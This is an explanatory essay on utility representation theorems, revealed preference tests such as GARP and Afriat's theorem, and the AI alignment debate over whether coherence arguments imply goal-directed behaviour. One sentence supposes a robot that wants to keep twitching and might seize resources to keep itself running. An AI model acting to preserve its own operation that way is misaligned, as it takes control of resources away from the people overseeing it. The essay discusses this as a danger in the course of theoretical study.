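# Can any behaviour be represented by a utility function, and what does it show if it can?

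## What it means for a utility function to represent choices

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might choose. An agent maximises a utility function if it always picks an option with the highest number among those available. Economists describe consumers this way, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the idea to reason about what advanced machines would do. The agent need not calculate with the function or know that it exists. The university textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) requires only that an observer can describe the agent as if it chose the best option each time.

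Whether any behaviour can be represented by a utility function depends on what "behaviour" means, and competent people who use the word differently make opposite claims that are both correct. The LessWrong post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* reconstructs an argument from an essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and accepts it as technically sound. The argument's first premise is that "Any behavior whatsoever maximizes some utility function". AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* credits the same observation to several people before Shah, and illustrates it with a creature that only twitches. Osborne and Rubinstein, however, give an example with only three options in which no utility function fits the choices.

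### Menus, choices and numbers

Suppose a café sells tea, coffee and water, and sometimes runs out of one of them. A *menu* is the set of options open to an agent on one occasion, so a customer who arrives after the water has run out faces the menu of tea and coffee. *Choice data* are a record of menus and what the agent chose from each. For example, one customer might choose tea when all three drinks are available, tea over coffee, tea over water, and coffee over water.

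A *preference relation* specifies, for each pair of options, whether the first is at least as good as the second. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them. If only one is at least as good as the other, the agent strictly prefers it. An observer can derive a preference relation from choices, as with the café customer, or attribute it to a mind before any choice takes place. Osborne and Rubinstein take the second approach. In their account, a person can have preferences about the weather, or about what she would have done 3,000 years ago, although she will never choose either.

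A preference relation is a ranking if it is complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other, so no two options are incomparable. *Transitivity* means, for example, that if tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee is at least as good as water, then tea is at least as good as water.

A utility function *represents* a preference relation if one option is at least as good as another exactly when the function gives it at least as high a number. It represents choice data if every chosen option has the highest number on its menu. Assigning 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water represents the café customer's choices. A *representation theorem* is a proof that some utility function of a stated kind represents preferences or choices if (and often only if) they meet certain conditions, called axioms.

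Under the definition for choice data, a function that gives all three drinks the number 0 fits whatever the customer does, because every drink then has the highest number on every menu. Osborne and Rubinstein rule this out by requiring the chosen option to have a higher number than every other option on its menu. The counts given later follow their rule.

### Numbering a ranking from the bottom

Every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has a utility function. We can construct one by giving the number 1 to the lowest-ranked option, or to all the lowest options if several tie, then giving 2 to the lowest of those that remain, again including ties, and so on until every option has a number.

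The recipe requires that there is always a lowest option. Going through the options one by one and keeping track of the lowest so far will find one. Completeness guarantees that each new option can be compared with the current lowest. If the new option is no better, it becomes the current lowest, and by transitivity every earlier option is at least as good as it. The search ends because there are finitely many options. The recipe also puts the numbers in the right order. If tea is strictly better than coffee, tea cannot be among the lowest options while coffee remains, so it is removed in a later round and gets a higher number. Options that tie are removed together and get the same number.

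Osborne and Rubinstein apply the recipe to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A filmgoer wants above all to sit as far back as possible, and within a row she prefers seats further to the left, near the exit. Row 1 is nearest the screen, and column 1 is furthest left. The seat in row 1, column 50 gets the number 1, its neighbour in column 49 gets 2, and so on up to 2,000 for row 40, column 1. Multiplying the row by 50, subtracting the column and adding 1 gives the same numbers. This formula represents her choices, though she presumably doesn't calculate it when she picks a seat.

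The two conditions are also necessary. Any two numbers can be compared, so a relation that leaves some pair of options unranked has no utility function in the sense defined here. A relation that contains a cycle has none either. If a customer strictly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, the number for tea would have to be higher than itself.

### Only the order of the numbers matters

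The numbers 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water are one of infinitely many sets of numbers that represent the customer's ranking. Two others are 5, −1 and −17, and 5,000, 11 and 10. In general, if a utility function represents a ranking, so does any function made from it by a transformation that always turns a higher number into a higher number. This is because representation depends only on which numbers are at least as high as which others, and such a transformation leaves that unchanged. For a finite set of options, any two utility functions that represent the same ranking also differ only by a transformation of this kind.

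These numbers therefore don't show how strongly the customer prefers tea. Tea's number is higher than coffee's by 1 in the first set and by 4,989 in the last, but her choices are the same in both cases. The ranking they represent never included strength of preference, because the answers that Osborne and Rubinstein allow are of the form "I prefer a to b", with no place for "slightly" or "much".

In *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, Rubinstein (2012) distinguishes two kinds of utility function. One is a measurement that produces the ranking, such as height for someone who prefers taller basketball players, and it has a meaning of its own. An observer constructs the other afterwards to represent a ranking already given, and it has no meaning beyond that ranking. Many disputes about utility functions depend on which kind a writer has in mind.

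### Why infinite sets need a further condition

Numbering from the bottom can fail when there are infinitely many options, because there may be no lowest one. Rubinstein gives a method that still works if the options can be put in a list (first, second, third and so on without end). The first option gets 0. Each later option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Any other option gets a number between −1 and 1 that is higher than those of the earlier options ranked below it and lower than those of the earlier options ranked above it. Such a number always exists, because there is another number between any two.

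Some sets, such as the points of a square, are too large to list. Suppose an agent chooses among these points instead of cinema seats, and each point has two coordinates between 0 and 1. The agent wants the first coordinate to be as high as possible and looks at the second only to break ties. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. The ranking is complete and transitive, but no real-valued function represents it.

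The proof, which Osborne and Rubinstein credit to a footnote in a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu, is by contradiction. For any first coordinate *x*, the agent prefers (*x*, 1) to (*x*, 0), so a utility function would have to give (*x*, 1) a higher number, leaving a gap between the two numbers. With a larger *x*, both points are better than either of these, so the new gap lies wholly above the old one and the gaps never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so every *x* between 0 and 1 would have a fraction to itself. But the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that there are too many numbers between 0 and 1 for each to have a different fraction.

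Debreu's theorem gives a condition that rules out such cases. A preference relation is *continuous* if, whenever an agent strictly prefers one option to another, small enough changes to either option leave that preference unchanged. Rubinstein proves a version of the theorem in which the options are points in a finite-dimensional space and the set of options contains the straight line between any two of its members. Every continuous ranking of such a set can be represented by a continuous utility function. The lexicographic agent's preferences are not continuous. It prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0), but any reduction in the first coordinate of (1, 1), however small, reverses the preference.

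*Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) traces an earlier, simpler version of Debreu's result, for rankings without ties, to a 1941 paper by Samuel Eilenberg.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. An agent who cares only about the whole-number part of a quantity is indifferent between 1.2 and 1.9 but strictly prefers 2 to either. These preferences are not continuous, but the whole-number part is a utility function for them. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) states the exact condition, also due to Debreu. A ranking of a set too large to list has a utility function if and only if the set contains a listable collection of options that is dense in the ranking. This means that whenever one of two options outside the collection is better than the other, some member of the collection ranks between them.

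*Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (Varma, 1989) criticises a finance text by Fama and Miller for claiming that completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function when the options are bundles of goods in any real quantities. Varma points out that they are not enough even with a single good. The lexicographic agent still has clear preferences. Rubinstein calls its procedure simple and commonly used, and it can choose a best option from any finite menu. However, no assignment of real numbers to all its options at once can preserve its ranking. Real choice data are always finite, so when they fail to fit a utility function, the cause must be the choices themselves.

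### What the hypothesis rules out

The *empirical content* of a hypothesis is the set of possible observations that it rules out, so a hypothesis with no empirical content is consistent with every possible observation. If the hypothesis is that the café customer has a utility function, its empirical content depends on which menus an observer sees the customer choose from. Osborne and Rubinstein count the possibilities when the observer has recorded choices from all the menus of two or three drinks. Listing the possibilities gives the counts for smaller cases.

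| Menus on record | Possible records | Records that fit a utility function |
|---|---|---|
| All three drinks, once | 3 | 3 |
| Tea or coffee; coffee or water | 4 | 4 |
| Each of the three pairs | 8 | 6 |
| Each of the three pairs, and all three drinks | 24 | 6 |

The hypothesis about the customer is the same in every row, but what it rules out depends on which menus are recorded. With a single menu it rules out nothing, since the observer can always assign utility 1 to the chosen drink and 0 to the others. With two pairs it still rules out nothing. With all three pairs it rules out the two circular patterns. When the full menu is added, it rules out 18 of the 24 possible records, and the remaining six correspond to the six ways of ranking three drinks without ties.

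### Four meanings of "behaviour"

Whether every behaviour maximises some utility function therefore depends on what counts as behaviour, and writers use the word for at least four things. The claim is true for the first two, provided that the utility function is allowed to assign numbers to whole courses of events, and false for the other two.

Behaviour can mean one observed *history*, the whole sequence of an agent's observations and actions up to a given moment. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses the word this way, and notes that whatever an agent's history, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. This resembles the first row of the table, where only one choice is recorded, so no other choice can conflict with it.

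A *policy* contains far more information, because it specifies what the agent does after every possible history, including histories that never occur. According to a reviewer's summary of Rohin Shah's essay, any policy can still be regarded as maximising some utility function, so the requirement to maximise expected utility is to that extent vacuous.

Economists usually use "behaviour" to mean choices from many overlapping menus whose options the observer described in advance. Rubinstein treats behaviour in this sense as the answers to a long hypothetical questionnaire, with one question for each menu the agent might face, and notes that an observer will see at most a few of the answers. A utility function must now give tea the same number whether or not water is on offer, so choices can conflict with one another. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) tests for such conflicts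 when the data are purchases at given prices. The options must be described in advance because an observer who could decide afterwards that tea with water on offer is a different drink from tea without it could explain away any conflict.

Finally, behaviour can mean choices among *lotteries*, options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The usual hypothesis is that the agent maximises *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. This requires more than a ranking. Suppose the café customer prefers letting a fair coin decide between tea and water to having tea for certain, and prefers tea for certain to water for certain. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, but expected utilities cannot, because the coin toss's expected utility is the average of the utilities of tea and water, which is never higher than both.

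## Ways to fit a utility function to any behaviour

If any utility function is allowed, an observer can fit one to every policy and to every record of one choice from each menu. Three constructions do this. The first gives all options the same number. The second gives 1 to whatever the agent's policy does after each history and 0 to everything else. The third lets an option's number change with the menu. Each proof takes a few lines, but each construction relies on something that a stricter definition of a utility function would forbid.

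### The same number for everything

A utility function that assigns 0 to every option fits any choices, as long as a chosen option is allowed to tie with the options the agent rejected. It also fits any choices between lotteries, because every lottery then has an expected utility of 0.

Osborne and Rubinstein's rule forbids such ties. Economists who study purchases can instead rule out constant utility by requiring that utility rise with consumption, so that two loaves have a higher number than one. This requirement also makes the hypothesis testable to some degree. If a shopper buys one loaf when she could have afforded two, and has no other use for the money, no function that meets the requirement fits her choice.

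Constant functions also turn up in reinforcement learning, where a reward function gives an AI agent a score at each step and the agent learns to collect a high total. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a reward function trivial if every policy earns the same total under it. They ask when two reward functions conflict, meaning that they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A constant function never ranks one policy above another, so it conflicts with no reward function and fits all behaviour.

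### A score of 1 for following the policy

A utility function that takes histories into account can avoid ties. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Shah supposes that an observer knows an agent's entire policy. The utility U(*h*, *a*) of taking action *a* after history *h* is 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 otherwise. The agent's total utility is the sum of these values over all its steps.

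The utility function assigns 1 to each step at which the agent follows the policy and 0 to each step at which it departs from it. An agent that always follows the policy therefore gets the highest possible total for a given number of steps, and an agent that departs from it even once gets less. If the run never ends, later steps have to count for less than earlier ones, because otherwise both totals would be infinite.

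One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it can twitch or keep still at each of three steps, and its policy is to twitch whatever has happened before. Here U is the number of twitches, from 0 if the robot keeps still throughout to 3 if it twitches at every step. The robot therefore maximises U, although it does not calculate U or compare actions.

The construction can fail unless utility can depend on the agent's actions as well as on the resulting state of the world. For example, a robot might walk forever from the attic to the bedroom to the kitchen and back to the attic, although it could stay in any of the three rooms. If its utility at each step depended only on which room it was in, and the rooms had different utilities, it would do better to stop in the best one. So the only functions of this kind that fit its walk give all three rooms the same utility, which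 is constant utility again. Shah's function avoids this problem because it gives 1 to the act of leaving each room for the next.

A commenter on Shah's post proposed restricting utility to states of the world in this way. Shah replied that he would first want a reason to think that an AI system has preferences over states. He also argues in the post that a function of momentary states cannot capture everything people care about.

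### When the run can end early

The proof has a gap if the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts. For the twitching robot, the total is the number of twitches. Suppose a run lasts up to ten steps, but the robot's plug is loose at the start. If the robot twitches at the first step, the plug falls out and the run ends. If it keeps still, someone pushes the plug back in. A robot that always twitches scores 1, while a robot that keeps still once and then twitches nine times scores 9. So the function built from the always-twitching robot's policy ranks a different policy higher.

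A co-author of the paper that Shah credits for the construction pointed this out in a comment and corrected it by giving the agent 0 at every step after its first departure from the policy, whatever it does. The robot that keeps still to save its plug then scores 0, and the robot that always twitches still scores 1. In general, two agents have equal totals until one of them departs from the policy. From that step on, that agent gets nothing, while the other gets at least 1 more. Shah accepted the point and explained that he had been assuming runs that never end, for which he thought either version works.

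Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning different numbers. They consider policies that depend only on the current state, and give 0 to every action the policy may take and −1 to every other action. An agent that follows the policy then scores 0 however long the run lasts, and no agent can score more than 0. The numbers don't need to depend on earlier departures from the policy, because a longer run cannot make up for a penalty.

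The correction also separates Shah's robot, which just twitches, from an easily confused alternative, a robot that wants to twitch as often as possible. Shah's uncorrected function would suit the robot that wants to keep twitching. That robot might seize resources to keep itself running, and Shah agrees that a very intelligent one would be dangerous. According to the LessWrong post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah's robot maximises the corrected function, which gives 1 to whatever its twitching actually brings about and 0 to anything else. The outcome still gets 1 if the twitching pulls out the robot's plug.

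### Earlier versions of the argument

Shah credits the construction to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who used it for a different purpose. They proposed using a user's feedback to train a model of what the user wants, and then training an agent on the rewards this model gives. They therefore needed to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends. If H is not empty, a suitable function is one that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Leike and colleagues call this example trivial, and add that in practice a model might be unable to represent such a function or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

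The argument works whether or not the histories in H are good. If H contains the histories that a twitching robot would produce, the same reward function makes twitching optimal. The reward function also includes the correction for runs that end early, because a history that contains a wrong action can never return to H.

The argument appears even earlier in a draft of Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011), which assigns a whole history utility 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. Dewey had hoped to show that all agents of a certain utility-maximising kind share some characteristic pattern of behaviour, but he concluded that he could not, because any agent can be written in that form.

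Making one policy the best is easier than reproducing a whole ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot whose total reward is the sum of the numbers assigned to the rooms it cleans. Suppose the owner would like just the attic or just the bedroom cleaned, but would rather have neither cleaned than both. The numbers for the two rooms would each have to be above zero and their sum below zero, which is impossible. But any single plan can have the highest total if the rooms in it have positive numbers and the others have negative ones. Skalse and colleagues credit Abel and colleagues (2021) with the more general result that reward functions that depend only on the current state and action cannot reproduce every ranking of policies.

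### Numbers that change with the menu

A similar trick works for choice data. Let *u*(*x*, *M*) be 1 if *x* is the option the agent chose from menu *M*, and 0 if it is any other option on that menu. The chosen option is then the only one on each menu with a utility of 1, so this function satisfies even the rule against ties.

Suppose a café customer chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. No utility function that gives each drink a fixed value fits this circular pattern, but a menu-dependent function does, because it lets a drink's value vary with the other drinks on offer.

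| Menu | Choice | Number for tea | Number for coffee | Number for water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | Tea | 1 | 0 | – |
| Coffee or water | Coffee | – | 1 | 0 |
| Water or tea | Water | 0 | – | 1 |

A menu-dependent utility function can give tea the number 1 when the alternative is coffee and 0 when the alternative is water. With three drinks, there are four possible menus of two or more. An ordinary function assigns three numbers, one for each drink, while a menu-dependent function assigns nine, one for each drink on each menu where it appears. Each of the nine numbers is used for only one choice, so the choices cannot conflict. Menu-dependent functions can therefore fit all 24 possible records of one choice from each menu, whereas ordinary functions can fit only six.

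The construction lets an option's number depend on what else is on offer, which amounts to treating tea as a different option on each menu. Whether an observer may do that is a separate dispute. It also assumes that only one option is ever chosen from each menu. If a customer picks tea from the full menu on Monday and coffee from the same menu on Tuesday, the construction works only if the two drinks have the same number or the observer counts Monday's and Tuesday's menus as different.

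Shah's function works the same way but uses the history instead of the menu. A history grows with every step, so an agent never faces the same one twice in a single run, which removes the problem of repeated menus.

In both cases the observer writes the function after learning the behaviour, and copies the behaviour into it. If the robot had kept still, the observer would have assigned the 1s to keeping still. An observer could write down a constant utility function before seeing the agent, but no behaviour could refute it either. A critic on LessWrong called Dewey's version the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. The critic argued that a machine built to maximise it would have to run a copy of the original agent, see what the copy does, label that action 1 and then perform it, so the label would play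 no part in choosing the action. A defender answered that such a machine still gives every action a number and takes the action with the highest. That is correct as a claim about representation, because the definition does not restrict where the numbers come from.

### Policies that leave the action to chance

The policies considered so far pick a definite action after each history. Leike and colleagues also allow policies that give only the probabilities of the possible next actions. Suppose a robot twitches left or right with equal probability and never keeps still. Under the scoring that Skalse and colleagues use, both twitches get 0 and keeping still gets −1, so the robot's policy is optimal. But always twitching left is also optimal, and so is twitching left 99 times in 100, so the function shows which actions the robot may take but not how likely each one is.

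If utilities attach to histories, then whatever the numbers, a randomising policy can maximise expected utility only by tying with a policy that doesn't randomise. A randomising policy is a mixture of policies that don't, and its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs. An average cannot be higher than every number in it, so at least one policy in the mixture does at least as well as the mixture. An observer could instead assign numbers to policies, with 1 for this exact mixture and 0 for any other, but the function would no longer be an expected utility.

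This matters for the twitching robot, because Shah liked a commenter's suggestion that it be a random number generator connected to motors. When someone objected that a robot might try to avoid breaking down, he answered that if this one did break down, it must have been maximising a function that gave 1 to breaking at that exact moment. His answer works for a single observed history, which always fits some utility function, as AI Impacts noted, but not for the robot's policy. Suppose the robot twitches left, right, right, and the observer gives that history 1 and all others 0. The robot had a one in eight chance of producing that history, so its expected utility was 1/8, while a robot built to produce that sequence would have had an expected utility of 1.

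### Whether the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is empty

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between lotteries have an expected-utility representation if and only if they meet certain axioms. Shah argues that this theorem still has content even though every policy maximises some utility function, because his example never tests the axioms. In a deterministic world, a policy leads to one history, so an observer sees the agent choose that history over the others but never sees it choose between lotteries. Most of the axioms concern lotteries. Without them, the theorem requires only a transitive ranking of histories, which the observer can always construct by putting the chosen history at the top.

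The argument does not require a deterministic world. If chance affects what the robot observes, following its policy still earns the highest possible score at every step. The robot now chooses between lotteries, but every history records the robot's own actions, so two different actions can never lead to the same history. The observer can therefore rank every outcome of the chosen action above every outcome of the others. The axioms are more restrictive when the same outcomes appear in several lotteries, because the agent's choices can then be inconsistent.

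An agent's ordinary life may never include such choices, but an experimenter can sometimes arrange them. Someone with a saved copy of a software agent could offer it tea or coffee, then coffee or water, then water or tea, restoring the copy before each new choice. If the outcomes are simply the three drinks, a circular pattern of choices would refute the hypothesis that the agent has a utility function. A critic of Shah's post similarly argued that the claim about histories works less well once the observer specifies everything a system would do, including in situations that never arise, and that people can often do this in practice.

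Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation is not vacuous when we also know what a system would have done in other circumstances. His main conclusion, that theorems about it cannot by themselves show that AI is dangerous, did not change. A critic gave the example of an *E. coli* bacterium, which has to use limited resources efficiently as it swims in search of food, and expected such theorems to make predictions about it that could turn out to be wrong. Shah accepted that the theorems have content for a particular system once someone has specified what counts as a limited resource, which he said is often easy.

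## Choices that no utility function fits: revealed preference theory

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to state the theory of consumer demand in terms of prices, incomes and purchases, which an observer can see. Economists no longer believed that utility was a quantity in the mind, and Samuelson argued that without this belief, explaining behaviour by utility was circular. He had similar doubts about the indifference curves that had replaced it, and complained that even the most modern theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He started instead from a condition that a consumer's purchases could be seen to violate. His work grew into *revealed preference theory*, which gives exact conditions under which a record of choices fits a utility function.

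### What a purchase reveals

A bundle is a list of quantities, so (4, 2) means four units of the first good and two of the second. At prices (2, 1), this bundle costs 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. In general, *p*·*x* is the cost of bundle *x* at prices *p*, and *x*ₜ is the bundle a shopper buys when prices are *p*ₜ.

If she buys *x*ₜ when another bundle *y* costs no more (*p*ₜ·*y* ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ), she could have bought *y* instead, so economists call *x*ₜ *revealed preferred* to *y*, written *x*ₜ R *y*. If *y* costs strictly less, *x*ₜ is *strictly revealed preferred* to *y*, written *x*ₜ P *y*. The strict version assumes that utility rises with consumption. If *y* were as good as *x*ₜ, she would have bought *y* and spent the money left over on something extra. Without some such assumption, a constant utility function would fit every purchase.

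Samuelson's condition is now called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded a different one, she never buys the second when she could have afforded the first. In symbols, there are no two different bundles with *x*ₜ R *x*ₛ and *x*ₛ R *x*ₜ.

The table shows two shoppers, each with 10 to spend on each of two days.

| Shopper | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost that day of the bundle she bought on the other day |
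|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| Ann | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Beth | (2, 1) | (2, 6) | 10 | 14 |
| Beth | (1, 2) | (6, 2) | 10 | 14 |

Ann violates the weak axiom, and no utility function that rises with consumption fits her purchases. On the first day she could have bought (3, 4), which also costs 10, so the function must give (4, 2) at least as high a number as (3, 4). It must therefore give (4, 2) a higher number than (2, 4), which contains less than (3, 4). On the second day she could have bought (4, 3), so by the same reasoning (2, 4) must have a higher number than (4, 2). Beth's purchases don't conflict, because she couldn't afford either bundle on the day she bought the other. She buys more of whichever good is cheaper, while Ann buys more of whichever is more expensive.

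The weak axiom is enough to derive a law of demand without mentioning utility. Suppose the price of tea rises and a shopper gets just enough extra money to afford her old bundle. If she spends it all on a different bundle, the weak axiom implies that she couldn't have afforded the new bundle at the old prices. So the new bundle used to cost more than the old one, and now costs the same. Since only tea has become more expensive, the new bundle must contain less tea. *WARP and the Slutsky matrix* (Border 2016) gives a modern version of Samuelson's argument, which covers small changes in several prices at once.

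### Longer circles

With three or more goods, a shopper's choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still fit no utility function. Suppose a café changes its prices daily and a customer spends 2 each day.

| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of water | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | One tea |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | One coffee |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | One water |

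On Monday a shopper buys tea although coffee is cheaper, on Tuesday she buys coffee although water is cheaper, and on Wednesday she buys water although tea is cheaper. So tea is strictly revealed preferred to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. No two of these purchases conflict directly because, for example, she can't afford tea on the day she buys coffee.

Hendrik Houthakker's *strong axiom* (1950) rules out such circles of any length. If *x*₁ R *x*₂, *x*₂ R *x*₃ and so on up to *x*ₖ, and the bundles are all different, then *x*ₖ R *x*₁ must not hold. The weak axiom rules out only circles of two bundles.

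Both axioms are too strict for a shopper who is indifferent between bundles. If two goods cost 1 each and she buys (4, 6) one week and (6, 4) the next, she violates both axioms, although the utility function *a* + *b*, the total number of units, fits her purchases. GARP, the *generalised axiom*, allows such ties. It forbids a sequence *x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ only if *x*ₖ P *x*₁, so a circle violates GARP only if at least one step is strict. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the results for both axioms. The strong axiom is the right test for a utility function that has a single best bundle at any prices and income, and GARP is the right test if several bundles may tie for best. If there are only two goods, checking pairs of purchases for conflicts like Ann's is enough to establish GARP.

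GARP can also be too strict when goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example that amounts to a customer with 3 to spend each day. She buys a tea for 3 when coffee costs 2, and the next day she buys a coffee for 3 when tea costs 2. This violates GARP, but she may like the two drinks equally. A utility function that counts drinks fits both choices, because she can afford only one drink each day. The violation can't occur if she can spend the leftover money on a divisible good she values, even one the observer never sees, because buying the more expensive drink would then leave her with less of that good.

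### How far Ann is from consistency

A GARP test gives only a yes or no, so economists also measure how serious a violation is, usually with Sydney Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI. For a given number *e* between 0 and 1, the observer counts only comparisons in which the rejected bundle cost at most *e* times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest *e* at which the conflicts disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

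Ann spent 10 each day, and each rejected bundle cost 8. With *e* = 0.9, the limit is 9. Both rejected bundles cost less than that, so the conflict remains. With *e* = 0.8, the limit is 8, exactly what each rejected bundle cost, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference and the conflict disappears. The conflict returns at any *e* above 0.8, so Ann's index is 0.8, while Beth's is 1.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the 0.8 in terms of costs. Under some continuous, rising utility function, Ann could never have reached the same utility while saving noticeably more than 20% of what she spent. Under any continuous, rising utility function, on at least one day she could have saved 20%, or as close to that as one likes, and still reached the same utility.

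Many empirical papers instead describe a shopper with an index of 0.8 as "wasting" 20% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste presupposes some goal she could have reached more cheaply, and the goal can't be utility, since no utility function fits her choices. One could measure waste as the share of her spending she would save by buying each bundle at the other day's prices. For Ann this is 20%, because she would pay 16 instead of 20. But the two measures can differ. In one of Echenique's examples, scaled up tenfold here, a shopper buys (4, 8) at prices (0.5, 1) and (10, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). Her index is also 0.8, but swapping the days would cut her spending from 20 to 13, a saving of 35%.

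The index also doesn't reflect how often a shopper's tastes change. Echenique compares two people who each switch between the same two sets of preferences. One acts on the first set in nine periods out of ten, and the other alternates, yet both have an index of 0.8. He recommends that researchers adopt Polisson and Quah's wording.

A violation can also be expressed as the profit a trader could make from it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, describe a trader who buys each bundle at the prices that make it cheaper and sells it to the shopper at the prices she faced when she chose it. With Ann, the trader would buy each bundle for 8 and sell it for 10, making a profit of 4 on the two.

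### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that a shopper who maximises a rising utility function satisfies GARP. Going round a circle of purchases, the utility could never rise and would have to fall at the strict step, so the first bundle would have a higher number than itself. Afriat proved the harder converse in 1967, that GARP is all it takes. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues prove, the following four statements are equivalent for any finite record of purchases at positive prices:

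1. Some *locally non-satiated* preference relation fits the purchases. This means that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it, so the shopper is never completely satisfied.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ(*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ) for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the purchases.

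Economists call the conditions in the third statement the *Afriat inequalities*. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) repeats the economist Hal Varian's interpretation, in which *u*ₜ is the utility of the bundle the shopper bought and λₜ is the utility of a little more money at the time. The expression in brackets is how much more bundle *s* would have cost than that bundle. If *s* would have cost 2 less, its utility must be at least 2λₜ lower.

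Ann's purchases make the inequalities impossible to satisfy. Each time, the bundle she bought cost 2 more than the other, so *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is false because both λs are positive.

The inequalities have a solution for Beth, and they still have one if she also buys (3, 2) when each good costs 2. That bundle would have cost 8 on her first day and 7 on her second, so both earlier bundles are strictly revealed preferred to it. The proof by Dziewulski and colleagues assigns numbers from the top down, starting with bundles to which no other bundle is strictly revealed preferred, directly or through a chain. Beth's first two bundles get *u* = 0 and λ = 1. The inequalities then require *u*₃ to be at most 0 + (8 − 10) = −2 and at most 0 + (7 − 10) = −3, so the proof sets *u*₃ to −3. The first two bundles would each have cost 16 on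 the third day, so they can have utility 0 only if 0 ≤ −3 + λ₃(16 − 10), which means λ₃ must be at least ½. The proof's formula gives 1.

The utility of any bundle (*a*, *b*) is now the lowest of three numbers, one from each purchase:

- 2*a* + *b* − 10
- *a* + 2*b* − 10
- 2*a* + 2*b* − 13

On the first day Beth could afford only bundles with 2*a* + *b* at most 10. For each of these, the first number is at most 0, so the utility is also at most 0. For the bundle she bought, (2, 6), the three numbers are 0, 4 and 3, so its utility is 0, and she could not have afforded a better one. The same check works for her other two purchases.

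The general construction is

*U*(*x*) = the lowest value, over all purchases *t*, of *u*ₜ + λₜ(*p*ₜ·*x* − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ).

Each purchase sets an upper limit on utility. No bundle affordable at purchase *t* can have a utility above *u*ₜ, and the Afriat inequalities ensure that the limits from other purchases don't lower the utility of *x*ₜ below *u*ₜ. The proof uses GARP only once, to ensure that if two bundles are assigned to the same level, neither was strictly cheaper when the shopper bought the other.

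A computer can use linear programming to find the numbers or show that none exist. If they exist, the resulting function is only one of many that fit. We could have chosen a different λ₃ above, within limits, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that any transformation that preserves the order of the numbers gives another solution.

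### Why purchases cannot refute concavity

A utility function is *concave* if the utility of a mixture of any two bundles is at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. For example, (5, 5) is halfway between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so its utility must be at least the average of theirs. Textbooks often assume concavity, which looks like a substantial claim about tastes, since many people would rather have ten of one thing than five each of two.

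Afriat's theorem implies that if a finite record of a shopper's purchases at fixed prices fits some locally non-satiated preferences, it also fits a concave utility function, so the record cannot refute concavity separately. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes the two hypotheses as having the same empirical content, although the first seems much weaker. Chambers and Echenique (2022) write in *Empirical Welfare Economics* that concavity "comes for free" in data from one consumer.

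For example, suppose a shopper's utility from amounts *a* and *b* of two goods is *a*² + *b*², which is not concave. Her utility is 100 at (10, 0) but only 50 at (5, 5). Whatever the prices, she spends all her money on the cheaper good. A shopper with the concave utility function *a* + *b* can always do the same, because the cheaper good gives her the most units for her money. An observer who sees only purchases therefore can't tell that the first shopper dislikes mixtures.

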